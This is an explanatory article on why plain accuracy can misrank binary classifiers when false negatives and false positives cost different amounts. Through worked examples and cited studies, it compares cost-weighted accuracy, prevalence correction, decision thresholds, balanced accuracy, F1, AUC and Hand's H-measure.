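# Why plain accuracy can misrank classifiers when errors and fairness violations have unequal costs

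## What does accuracy measure, and what does it leave out?

Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. A classifier is a rule for assigning new cases to classes, such as malignant or benign for a tumour, or fraudulent or legitimate for a payment. Today the rule is usually a model that has learned from past examples. A binary classifier has two classes, which by convention are called positive and negative. The positive class is usually whatever people are looking for, so a patient with cancer may well be a positive case.

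Developers test a classifier on cases whose true class they know and that they did not use in training. They very often choose between classifiers by comparing accuracy, the share of these cases that each one classifies correctly. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, but some mistakes do much more harm than others, and mistakes sometimes fall mostly on one group of people. A ranking by accuracy can then put the wrong classifier first.

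### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

Most classifiers compute a score for each case, ideally the probability that the case is positive, and label the case positive if the score is at or above a threshold. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the documentation of the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, uses the weather to explain why these are separate steps. Estimating the chance of rain is a statistical problem, while deciding whether to take an umbrella is a different kind of problem. The library's default threshold is a probability of 0.5, which the documentation describes as a poor fit for most uses. A doctor looking for tumours may want to flag a patient whose probability is far below 0.5, because missing a cancer is much worse than ordering further tests.

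Each decision a classifier makes has one of four outcomes. A true positive is a positive case that it flags, and a false negative is one that it misses. A false positive is a negative case that it flags, and a true negative is one that it leaves alone. A confusion matrix is a table that counts all four. The one below covers 100 cases, a tenth as many as an example in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026).

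| | Classifier says positive | Classifier says negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives | 10 |
| Truly negative | 9 false positives | 81 true negatives | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Ten of the 100 cases are truly positive, a prevalence of 10%. The classifier missed 2 of the 10 positives, a false negative rate of 20%, and flagged 9 of the 90 negatives, a false positive rate of 10%. Medical papers usually give the complements of these rates, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Because the two error rates have different denominators, the lower rate can go with the larger number of errors, as it does here with 9 false positives and 2 false negatives.

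Moving the threshold changes the decisions people receive, trading one error rate against the other, without changing the model. Baygin and colleagues constructed scores for 2,000 test cases, 200 of them positive, and applied several thresholds to them. At 0.5 the classifier missed 18% of the positives (36 cases) and wrongly flagged 6% of the negatives (108 cases). At 0.28 it missed only 5% of the positives (10 cases) but wrongly flagged 19% of the negatives (about 350 cases).

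Accuracy adds up the correct decisions and divides by the number of cases. In the table that is 8 plus 81 out of 100, or 89%. The same figure follows from the error rates:

accuracy = 1 − [prevalence × false negative rate + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate]

With the numbers above, accuracy is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.89. Prevalence sets the weight of each error rate. At 10% prevalence, a one-point change in the false positive rate moves accuracy nine times as far as a one-point change in the false negative rate, because there are nine times as many negatives as positives.

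Accuracy depends on both the classifier and the population it is tested on. Baygin and colleagues held the two error rates at 20% and 10% and varied only the prevalence. Accuracy was 85% when half the cases were positive and 90% when one in a thousand was. A developer who saw only those two figures might well conclude that the second came from a better classifier, even though the error rates were the same.

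### Why accuracy became the default

A single number such as accuracy always ranks classifiers, apart from ties. The main alternative in the 1990s and 2000s was the ROC curve, which plots the share of positives found against the false positive rate at every threshold. When two curves cross, comparing the algorithms "does not always produce an obvious order", according to the blog post *ROC vs. Accuracy vs. AROC*.

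Accuracy can also be calculated from the decisions and the true classes alone. Weighting the errors would require someone to state how bad a missed tumour is compared with a needless biopsy, and colleagues may disagree about that. A developer can also use accuracy to compare different types of model, such as a decision tree and a neural network, on the same test cases, whether or not the models can produce probabilities.

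Accuracy is also common because of habit and software defaults. In 2008 the computer scientist Japkowicz described the de facto procedure most experimenters followed, which was to choose a metric, "often accuracy", gather some standard data sets and strong existing algorithms, and run the comparison. Every classifier in the scikit-learn library is now scored by accuracy by default, using a method inherited from *ClassifierMixin*.

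In December 2025, *SLEP025* formally proposed that the project change this default (Lorentzen, 2025). Lorentzen argued that the default's convenience had led to "blind usage, without critical thinking", and objected to the method's fixed 50% threshold and to accuracy as a poor way to evaluate predicted probabilities. Over about two years, the project would have replaced accuracy with a measure based on the squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. Lorentzen also listed reasons for doing nothing, mostly practical ones such as sparing users any changes and the project any effort. The project rejected the proposal.

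Objections to comparing classifiers by accuracy date back to at least the 1990s. In *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) examined the practice with standard algorithms on standard benchmark data and reported "serious concerns" about it.

### Which errors, and whose

Suppose a second classifier sorts the same 100 cases. It finds only one of the ten positives and wrongly flags two of the negatives, so it makes eleven errors (nine false negatives and two false positives) and has an accuracy of 89%. The classifier in the table has the same accuracy because it also made eleven errors, but two were false negatives and nine were false positives. If the cases are cancer screenings, the second classifier misses nine cancers, while the one in the table misses two.

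Accuracy gives every correct decision a value of 1 and every mistake a value of 0. In the syphilis example from *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), treating a patient who has the disease and leaving a patient without it untreated both earn 1, while failing to treat the first patient and treating the second both earn 0. The paper describes this scheme as "impractically neutral with regard to cost". A developer who uses accuracy has set the cost ratio, the cost of one false negative divided by the cost of one false positive, to 1, usually without having thought about it.

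Accuracy also doesn't measure how errors are distributed across groups. Suppose the 100 cases in the table come from two towns, each with 50 people and five positives. If the two missed patients live in different towns, the false negative rate is 20% in both. If they live in the same town, the rate is 40% there and zero in the other town. Such a gap in error rates between groups is a fairness violation, but accuracy is 89% either way.

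### Why a rule that finds nothing can score 99%

A rule that ignores the data and calls all 100 cases negative makes only ten errors, so its accuracy is 90%. That ranks it above the classifier in the table, even though the classifier finds eight of the ten positives. A classifier that misses 20% of positives and wrongly flags 10% of negatives ranks below the all-negative rule whenever fewer than about 11% of cases are positive.

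The rarer the positives, the higher the accuracy of a rule that labels every case negative. Baygin and colleagues consider a test set of 10,000 cases, 1% of them positive. The rule gets 9,900 cases right, an accuracy of 99%, but finds none of the 100 positives. Their screening model finds 80 of them and wrongly flags 495 negatives, for an accuracy of 94.9%. A developer who ranks the two by accuracy would therefore choose the rule over the model.

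Textbooks usually file this under class imbalance, where one class greatly outnumbers the other. *An empirical evaluation of imbalanced data strategies* (2018) reports that published research on imbalance mostly deals with data in which the rarer class makes up between 1% and 10% of cases. Imbalance explains how a useless rule can reach 99% accuracy, but not why ranking that rule first is a mistake. The empty rule makes 100 errors and the screening model makes 515, so if a missed case and a false alarm were equally bad, the empty rule would do less harm and accuracy would have ranked the two correctly. The ranking seems wrong to most people because they assume, without saying so, that missing a sick patient is much worse than calling back a healthy one.

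Unequal costs can also make accuracy misleading when the classes are balanced. Suppose a test set has 50 positives and 50 negatives. One classifier misses ten positives and raises no false alarms, while another misses no positives and raises ten false alarms. Both score 90%, and rebalancing cannot separate them because the classes are already balanced. For this reason, *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) lists class imbalance and unequal error costs as separate conditions under which metrics disagree. Prevalence does not determine cost either, and rare outcomes are often the more costly ones, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) note in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*.

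### How common accuracy is

Flores and colleagues also tried to measure how much researchers rely on each metric. They collected 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML, a leading general conference on machine learning; FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency; and CHIL, on machine learning for health. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, pick out the papers with binary classifiers and list the metrics in each. Among those papers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, 61.3% at FAccT and 33.6% at CHIL. The most common metric at CHIL, appearing in 78.8% of those papers, was the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model's scores rank positive cases above negative ones.

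FAccT's place at the top is striking because much of the conference is about unequal treatment of groups. However, a paper there may report accuracy alongside each group's error rates, and the survey would still count that paper.

The exact percentages could be off by several points because of how the papers were coded. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model than Haiku, reviewed the papers Haiku had picked out and confirmed the pattern, but it did not look for classifier papers Haiku had missed. People checked only a handful of papers. In those, the coding reliably recorded whether a paper reported accuracy, but whether a paper used precision and recall as metrics in their own right was sometimes a judgement call. The broad finding that more than half of the relevant papers at the two non-medical conferences report accuracy still seems safe.

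An audit with human readers supports the same conclusion in a narrower field. For *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 101 papers from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs, and two of the team read each paper. Of the 97 papers that tested classifiers, 38 (39.2%) reported accuracy, which the team found surprising given how widely known the criticism of it is. Defective components are nearly always the minority in such data, so the empty rule scores well on accuracy. However, the median paper in the sample used three metrics, so accuracy was often reported alongside others, and neither survey shows how often it decided which classifier ranked first.

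### Why the order matters more than the score

Suppose a team trains five classifiers and plans to deploy one. If the test set overstates all five scores by ten points, the team expects too much of its classifier but still picks the best one. If the test set instead ranks a worse classifier first, the team deploys that one and discards the best, and it will probably never find out, because nobody collects results for a model that is not in use.

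Research follows the same principle. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best earlier result on a shared test. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt argues that rankings are the main scientific product of such tests, because rankings carry over to new data and scores do not. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot to match the image collection ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the important models of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

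That is good evidence that a ranking holds when the data change, but not that it would hold if the errors were weighted differently. Liu and colleagues warn that rankings may vary substantially from one metric to another, so that a team can base a deployment decision on a score that is mathematically valid but misleading in practice. If one classifier has both the lower false negative rate and the lower false positive rate, though, accuracy ranks it first at any prevalence, and so does any scheme that penalizes both errors. The ranking is open to dispute when each classifier is better on one kind of error, as with the two that scored 89%.

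## When does accuracy choose the more costly classifier?

When one classifier makes fewer errors of one kind and another makes fewer of the other kind, accuracy ranks them correctly if both kinds cost about the same, but may rank them wrongly if one kind costs much more. Their error counts determine the cost ratio at which accuracy starts to misrank them.

### Total cost

The total cost of a classifier's mistakes on a test set is

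total cost = C_FN × FN + C_FP × FP

where FN and FP are the numbers of false negatives and false positives, and C_FN and C_FP are the costs of one of each. The costs need not be in money. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, also counts wasted time and the severity of an illness.

The cost of a mistake is how much worse the wrong decision turns out than the right one for the same case. Suppose a bank treats customers who will default as the positive class. If it lends to one of them, it loses 5 units that it would have kept by refusing, so a false negative costs 5. If it refuses a customer who would have repaid, it forgoes a profit of 1, so a false positive costs 1. These figures come from a cost table published with the German credit dataset. Elkan criticizes the table because its totals do not match the bank's actual gains and losses. This mismatch does not affect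 the ranking, because it is the same for every classifier tested on the same customers.

Doubling both costs doubles every classifier's total cost without changing the ranking, so only the ratio of the false negative cost to the false positive cost matters. The simplest choice is to set the false positive cost to 1, which makes the false negative cost equal to the ratio.

When the ratio is 1, false negatives and false positives cost the same, so the classifier with the highest accuracy also has the lowest total cost. Flores and colleagues express this in terms of regret, the average cost per case above that of a perfect classifier. They scale the costs so that one false negative and one false positive together cost 1. When the two costs are equal, each error costs one half, so accuracy = 1 − 2 × regret. A classifier that makes 18 errors in 100 cases has a regret of 0.09 and an accuracy of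 82%.

Prostate cancer screening shows how odd the equal-cost assumption can be. A missed cancer may kill the patient, while needless treatment may cause erectile dysfunction. A patient whose cancer is caught also goes through treatment, so the cost of missing the cancer is the harm of death minus the harm of treatment. The two errors cost the same only if treatment is half as bad as death, and patients differ in how they would weigh those harms.

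A classifier that makes fewer errors of both kinds ranks first whatever the costs, but experiments suggest that developers can't count on having one. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, looked for data sets on which one learning algorithm was the best choice at every threshold. In the 1998 study by Provost and colleagues, only one of ten standard data sets had such an algorithm. In an earlier study, Bradley compared six algorithms on six medical data sets, and none of the data sets had one. These counts probably overstate how often a real choice depends on the costs, because it is much harder to be best at every threshold than to beat one rival at one threshold, and some of the algorithms' ROC curves nearly coincided. The studies also tested only algorithms from the 1990s.

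### Three classifiers and their break-even ratios

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) compares two classifiers on 100 cases, 20 of them positive. Classifier A calls every case negative. Classifier B finds 15 of the positives and wrongly flags 30 negatives. The table adds a third, classifier C, which finds 12 positives and wrongly flags 10 negatives. The cost ratio is 9, so each false negative adds 9 to the total cost and each false positive adds 1.

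| Classifier | False negatives | False positives | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 80% | 180 |
| B | 5 | 30 | 65% | 75 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 82% | 82 |

From best to worst, the classifiers rank C, A, B by accuracy and B, C, A by cost. B is the least accurate but has the lowest cost, and A's cost is more than twice that of either of the others.

Whether B is better than A depends on how many false alarms a missed positive is worth. B raises 30 more false alarms than A and misses 15 fewer positives, which is two false alarms for each positive saved. That is a good trade if a miss costs more than two false alarms, and a bad one if it costs less. The break-even ratio of A and B is therefore 2. In general,

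break-even ratio = extra false positives ÷ false negatives avoided

B raises 20 more false alarms than C and misses three fewer positives, so they break even at 20/3, or about 6.7. C raises 10 more than A and misses 12 fewer, so they break even at 10/12, or about 0.83. These three numbers fix the order at every cost ratio:

| Cost ratio | Order, cheapest first |
|---|---|
| Below 0.83 | A, C, B |
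| 0.83 to 2 | C, A, B |
| 2 to 6.7 | C, B, A |
| Above 6.7 | B, C, A |

Accuracy ranks the classifiers correctly only for cost ratios between 0.83 and 2. The most accurate classifier remains the best choice up to a ratio of 6.7, so a developer who needs only the best classifier can rely on accuracy over a wider range of cost ratios than one who needs the whole ranking.

As the cost ratio rises, the difference in cost between two classifiers changes at a constant rate, so it can switch sign only once, at the break-even ratio. Ranking by accuracy is the same as ranking by cost at a ratio of 1. Accuracy therefore ranks the more costly classifier higher exactly when the break-even ratio lies between 1 and the actual cost ratio. If the actual ratio is 9, this happens with A and B and with B and C, but not with A and C.

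A classifier can be much more accurate than another and still cost more. C is 17 points more accurate than B but costs more, while it is only two points more accurate than A and costs less than half as much.

Estimates of real cost ratios are often far from 1. For auditors who predict bankruptcy, Lombardo and colleagues cite one estimate of about 35 and another of 10 to 50. Even the wide range would be enough to choose B over A and C, since B has the lowest cost at every ratio above 6.7. Knowing only that a miss is worse than a false alarm would not be enough, because C has the lowest cost at a ratio of 5 and B at a ratio of 10.

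The cost ratio can also be far below 1. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* takes spam as the positive class and treats blocking a legitimate message as 999 times worse than letting spam through if the message would be lost for good, but only nine times worse if the sender could resend it. Those are cost ratios of 1/999 and 1/9. The more accurate of two spam filters may well be the one that blocks more legitimate mail.

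### Weighted accuracy

Weighted accuracy counts each positive case with a weight of w and each negative case with a weight of 1 − w:

weighted accuracy = [w × TP + (1 − w) × TN] ÷ [w × P + (1 − w) × N]

TP and TN are the numbers of true positives and true negatives, and P and N are the numbers of positive and negative cases in the test set. When w = 1/2, the weights cancel and the score is plain accuracy. For the score to rank classifiers by cost, w must equal C_FN ÷ (C_FN + C_FP), which is 0.9 when C_FN is nine times C_FP.

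With this weight, as Lombardo and colleagues prove, the score ranks classifiers exactly by total cost, provided that every false negative costs the same and every false positive costs the same. The positives that a classifier finds are all the positives minus the ones it misses, so TP = P − FN, and likewise TN = N − FP. Substituting these gives

weighted accuracy = 1 − [w × FN + (1 − w) × FP] ÷ [w × P + (1 − w) × N]

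Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C_FN + C_FP turns w into C_FN and 1 − w into C_FP:

weighted accuracy = 1 − total cost ÷ (C_FN × P + C_FP × N)

The last bracket is the cost of getting every case wrong, which is the same for all classifiers on one test set. A higher total cost therefore always means a lower weighted accuracy. In the example, the worst possible cost is 9 × 20 + 80 = 260, so A scores 1 − 180/260, or about 31%. B scores about 71% and C about 68%, so weighted accuracy ranks B first, C second and A last, the same order as ranking by lowest total cost.

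The idea is much older than this proof. According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, weighted accuracy corresponds to what the forecasting researcher Murphy called relative utility. In 2000, *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* used a version that counted each legitimate message as several messages, and compared every filter's score with the score for having no filter. Of its 2,893 messages, 16.6% were spam. If blocking a legitimate message is nine times as bad as letting spam through, having no filter gives a weighted accuracy of about 98%, so a filter's score means little unless it is compared with that figure.

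What the weights apply to also matters. A similar score, weighted classification accuracy, applies w to the share of positives classified correctly and 1 − w to the share of negatives classified correctly, so it ignores how many cases are in each class. Lombardo and colleagues tested both versions, along with plain accuracy, in a simulation of model selection. They generated about a hundred candidate classifiers along a single ROC curve, picked the best scorer on each metric, and calculated how much more it cost than the lowest-cost candidate.

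With 20% prevalence and a cost ratio of 99, the candidate with the best plain accuracy cost on average 591 units more than the lowest-cost candidate, and the one with the best weighted accuracy cost 1 unit more. With 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 9, both came within 7 units of the lowest cost, while the candidate chosen by the score that weights the shares cost 253 units more. At that prevalence, missing the only positive in 100 cases costs 9 and flagging all 99 negatives costs 99, so choosing by plain accuracy works well because the most accurate candidate flags almost nobody.

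The proof no longer holds when costs vary from case to case. A bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the amount of the payment, so ten small missed frauds may cost less than one large one. To see how much this matters, Lombardo and colleagues used data on phone customers who might leave and borrowers who might default. Across a wide range of prevalences and cost ratios, they compared the ranking of classifiers by weighted accuracy, using average costs, with the ranking by actual cost. The two rankings agreed well in nearly all settings, but not when about 2% of customers or fewer brought in at least 60% of the revenue.

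That result is probably somewhat optimistic. The experiment assigned predictions to customers at random, so the errors fell on large and small accounts alike. A real model might miss mostly the large accounts, and then its error counts would understate its cost. Provost and Fawcett suggest weighting each case in proportion to what a mistake on it would cost.

### When prevalence in use differs from prevalence in the test data

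Test sets often contain a larger share of positives than the population does, since developers want enough positives to learn from. The total cost on such a test set gives too much influence to false negatives. The correction is to multiply the cost ratio by the change in the odds, the number of positives per negative:

adjusted cost ratio = cost ratio × (odds in use ÷ odds in the test data)

Lombardo and colleagues give an equivalent formula for the weight w. In the example, the test data have 20 positives and 80 negatives, so the odds are 0.25. If only 5% of cases in deployment are positive, the odds are 5/95, or about 0.053. The cost ratio then falls from 9 to about 1.9, and w falls from 0.90 to 0.65. The next table shows the cost of 1,000 cases at three prevalences, with each classifier's error rates held fixed.

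| Prevalence in use | Adjusted cost ratio | Weight w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 0.90 | 1,800 | 750 | 820 |
| 5% | 1.9 | 0.65 | 450 | 469 | 299 |
| 2% | 0.73 | 0.42 | 180 | 413 | 195 |

A missed case costs nine times as much as a false alarm in every row, but the classifier with the lowest total cost differs from row to row. At 2% prevalence it is A, which detects no positive cases. Each false alarm costs little, but there are 49 healthy cases for every positive one, so the false alarms from B and C outweigh the benefit of the positives they detect.

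At 5% prevalence, plain accuracy on the original test set happens to rank the classifiers correctly, as C, A, B. The extra positives in the test data affect the ranking much as a cost ratio would. For example, accuracy on a test set that is half positive ranks classifiers exactly by cost if prevalence in use is 10% and the cost ratio is 9. A developer who balances a test set therefore chooses a cost ratio, perhaps without meaning to.

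Provost and Fawcett's results show the same dependence on prevalence with trained models. On the Road data set, with grass as the positive class, the two best methods were naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, and a combination of many decision trees. The results imply that naive Bayes has the lower cost at cost ratios above about 2.6 if the classes are balanced, but only above about 13 if there are five negatives for every positive. The break-even ratio therefore depends on both the pair of classifiers and the prevalence.

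The correction assumes that the error rates stay the same when prevalence changes. Elkan's version of this condition is that positives in use must look like positives in the test data, and negatives like negatives. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* considers this reasonable when a disease produces the features, as an infection produces a fever. The assumption is less safe when the features come before the outcome. If a clinic starts to see older patients, for instance, both the number of heart attacks and the kind of patient who has one may change, and adjusting w will not correct for that.

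### Why moving the threshold does not settle the choice

A sceptic might say the real mistake is leaving the threshold at 0.5, and that the developer could train the most accurate model and then move its threshold to suit the costs. B and C could even be the same model at two thresholds.

The best threshold follows from the costs. If the probability that a case is positive is p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

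p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold on the right-hand side is 1 − w. At a cost ratio of 9, it is 10%. In the spam research, where blocking legitimate mail was the worse error, the thresholds were 90% and 99.9%. At equal costs the threshold is 50%, the usual software default, so using that default weights both errors equally, as accuracy does.

In machine learning, the rule is commonly credited to Elkan's 2001 paper, which derives it for any two-class table of costs. Provost and Fawcett take the same rule from decision analysis. Flores and colleagues trace the cost model behind their version to a 1922 article by Angstrom on weather warnings.

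The rule assumes a calibrated model, meaning that about one in ten of the cases given a probability of 10% should turn out to be positive. Elkan notes that naive Bayes usually gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1, though it tends to put cases in the right order, and recommends finding the threshold for such models by experiment. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* shows that a weaker condition is enough. With a threshold of 10%, cases scoring above 10% must really be more than 10% likely to be positive, and cases scoring below it less than 10% likely. Giving 90% to a case that is really 60% likely to be positive doesn't change the decision.

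A change in prevalence also changes the probabilities. Elkan proves a formula for converting them, which amounts to multiplying the odds by the same factor that adjusts the cost ratio. A case with a 50% probability of being positive when 20% of cases are positive has a probability of about 17% when 5% are.

Even perfectly calibrated models with the right threshold can differ in cost in ways that accuracy does not show. Provost and Fawcett describe two models for a set of 50 positives and 50 negatives. Model D recognizes 20 of the positives and Model E recognizes 20 of the negatives, but neither can tell its other 80 cases apart. If both are calibrated, D gives each of its uncertain cases a 30/80 (37.5%) probability of being positive, and E gives each of its uncertain cases 50/80 (62.5%).

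At a threshold of 50%, D flags only the 20 positives it recognizes and misses 30. E flags its 80 uncertain cases and raises 30 false alarms. Both have an accuracy of 70%. A cost ratio of 9 moves the threshold to 10%. D then flags everyone, at a cost of 50, while E flags the same 80 cases as before, at a cost of 30. Moving the threshold cuts D's cost from 270 to 50, but D still cannot identify any healthy patients to clear. If D recognized 21 positives instead of 20, its accuracy would be 71% to E's 70%, but its cost would still be 50 to E's 30.

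A developer who picks the most accurate model first and adjusts its threshold afterwards would therefore keep D and discard E. To avoid this, the developer needs to set each model's threshold to suit the cost ratio and the prevalence in use before ranking the models by total cost or weighted accuracy. Classifiers that give only a decision, such as a fixed set of rules, have no threshold to adjust, so the developer can only compare their total costs.

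Some developers build the costs into training instead, by changing the mix of positives and negatives in the training data. Elkan shows that, for a standard algorithm with a 50% threshold, the number of negatives should be divided by the cost ratio, so at a ratio of 9 only one negative in nine remains. But Elkan also argues that this has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision tree methods, and recommends training on the original data and applying the costs to the resulting probabilities. Either way, the developer has to compare the costs of several candidate classifiers.

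Costs and prevalence may also change after a classifier is chosen. Fraud levels, for example, vary from month to month. Provost and Fawcett propose keeping only the classifiers that would have the lowest cost under some combination of costs and prevalence, and switching between them as conditions change. Their method would keep classifiers A, B and C, since each has the lowest cost at some cost ratio.

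## Do balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC rank classifiers any better?

Developers who distrust accuracy usually switch to balanced accuracy, F1 or the area under the ROC curve (AUC), but the choice of metric can change the ranking. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, trained four kinds of classifier on two public data sets and ranked them by ten measures. Some classifiers' ranks changed radically from one measure to the next. A developer can compute any of these scores without stating a cost ratio, but each score has costs built in and is a reliable guide to total cost only if those costs are roughly the real ones.

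### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives that a classifier finds and the share of negatives that it leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (TP ÷ P + TN ÷ N)

A rule that flags nobody scores 50% however rare the positives are, so it can no longer reach 99%. The substitution used for weighted accuracy gives

balanced accuracy = 1 − (N × FN + P × FP) ÷ (2 × P × N)

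The last bracket is the same for every classifier on one test set, so balanced accuracy ranks classifiers by N × FN + P × FP, the total cost when a false negative costs N and a false positive costs P. This implies a cost ratio equal to the number of negatives per positive, and a w of N ÷ (N + P), the share of negatives. At any other w, balanced accuracy will misrank some pairs of classifiers. Lombardo and colleagues derive the same condition for accuracy on a rebalanced data set, and point out that standard rebalancing methods implicitly rely on it.

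Balanced accuracy implies a cost ratio of 4 on the test set with classifiers A, B and C, which has 20 positives and 80 negatives. C scores 73.8%, B 68.8% and A 50%, which is the right order for any cost ratio between 2 and 6.7. This corrects accuracy's mistake of ranking A, which flags nobody, above B. But the actual ratio is 9, and at that ratio B should rank above C.

Balanced accuracy weights errors by class size, so at 1% prevalence a missed case counts 99 times as much as a false alarm. But the rarity of a disease doesn't determine how harmful it is to miss a case. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) calls weights based on class size "almost certainly inappropriate", because people choose them for convenience rather than by considering the harm each error does.

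Balanced accuracy's weights are sometimes about right. Hand and colleagues describe a fraud detector that correctly classifies 99% of fraudulent and 99% of legitimate transactions. If one transaction in 1,000 is fraudulent, then out of 100,000 transactions it catches 99 of the 100 frauds and raises 999 false alarms. It therefore beats flagging nothing only if a missed fraud costs more than about ten false alarms. Balanced accuracy is 99% for the detector and 50% for flagging nothing, whatever the costs. That ranking is probably correct for card fraud, since Hand and Anagnostopoulos estimate in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) that a false alarm may cost little more than a phone call, while a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. It could easily be wrong for a test with the same error rates that screens for a rare but mild illness and leads to an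 unpleasant follow-up test.

### F1

F1 combines two shares. Recall is the share of positives that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. F1 is their harmonic mean, an average that is low whenever either of them is low, and Liu and colleagues recommend it for imbalanced data for that reason. In counts,

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

The cost ratio implied by F1 depends on the highest F1 a model can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for a calibrated model, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1. Since the lowest-cost threshold is 1 − w, a maximum F1 of F corresponds to a cost ratio of (2 − F) ÷ F.

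| Best F1 the model can reach | Threshold that reaches it | Implied cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45% | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3 |
| 0.2 | 10% | 9 |

If a hospital improves its model and the best F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cost of a missed patient implied by F1 falls from 3 false alarms to 1.5, even though the patients are the same.

The same formula applies to rankings. By the definition of F1, all classifiers that score F on one test set have the same total cost when the cost ratio is (2 − F) ÷ F. C has an F1 of 0.57 and B has 0.46, which correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 3.3. C has the lower total cost at both ratios, so F1 ranks it first, which is a mistake when the ratio is 9. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) shows more generally that maximizing F1 and related measures reduces to minimizing a weighted cost of errors, but the developer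 does not choose the weights.

F1 cannot be higher than 1, so the implied ratio never falls below 1. F1 is therefore a poor fit for spam filters, where blocking a legitimate message is the worse error, unless the developer makes legitimate mail the positive class. Lipton and colleagues also show that when a model's scores carry no information, flagging every case maximizes F1. At 1% prevalence, that gives an F1 of about 0.02, compared with zero for flagging nobody.

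### AUC and Hand's criticism

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A model that orders the cases perfectly has an AUC of 1, and random scores give 0.5. Computing it requires the model's scores but no threshold, and prevalence does not affect it.

In Provost and Fawcett's example, model D recognizes 20 of the 50 positives and model E recognizes 20 of the 50 negatives. Both have an AUC of 0.7, although E has a much lower cost at a cost ratio of 9. If D recognized one more positive, its AUC would rise to 0.71 and it would rank above E, at the same cost ratio. Crossing ROC curves cause this problem, and people knew about it long before 2009.

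Hand argued that AUC has a deeper fault because it weights possible costs differently for models with different scores. For any given cost share, each model has a lowest achievable cost, reached at its best threshold. When the costs are uncertain, a sensible summary is the average of these lowest costs over the cost shares that might apply, with more weight on the likelier ones. Hand proved that AUC is a weighted average of these lowest costs, up to a linear rescaling, but that the weights come from the distribution of the model's own scores.

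For example, D gives its 80 uncertain cases 37.5%, which is the best threshold when a false negative is 1.67 times as bad as a false positive. E's 62.5% is the best threshold when the ratio is 0.6. AUC therefore puts 80% of its weight on a ratio of 1.67 for D, where false negatives are worse, and 80% on a ratio of 0.6 for E, where false positives are worse. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then calling whoever has the larger number taller.

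Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses one set of weights for every model. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, interpret it as the fraction by which a model reduces expected cost compared with one that cannot separate the classes at all. In one example, Hand fitted two simple models to data on bank customers, one using facts such as age and number of children and the other using housing costs and other outgoings. The second model had the higher AUC (0.591 to 0.567), but the first had the higher H-measure (0.038 to 0.035). Both models were barely better than chance and the gaps were small, so the example shows that the two measures can disagree but not that they often do.

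Someone still has to choose the weights. Hand recommended that researchers use their own and also report a version with standard weights, so that others can compare results. The original standard weights were symmetric around equal costs, with about 94% of the weight on cost ratios between 1/9 and 9. After hearing from users whose data had very few positives, Hand and Anagnostopoulos moved the peak to a cost ratio equal to the number of negatives per positive, which is the ratio balanced accuracy implies. The new weights are spread broadly, and when positives are very rare, about a fifth of the weight is on ratios above 9, compared with 3% before.

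### The reply, and decisions with a fixed number of places

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's result depends on assuming that users always pick the best threshold. Many users have never heard of ROC curves, and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on another. They assumed instead that the user picks a case at random and uses its score as the threshold, and that all cost shares are equally likely. Under those assumptions, expected cost falls linearly as AUC rises, and the weights are the same for every model. They also called the H-measure's standard weights arbitrary, which Hand had already admitted.

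The mathematics is sound, but it assumes that the user sets the threshold at random. With the two classes weighted equally, even a model that ranks every case perfectly then has an expected cost of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for random scores, because so many of the thresholds are bad. Few developers would choose a model on that assumption.

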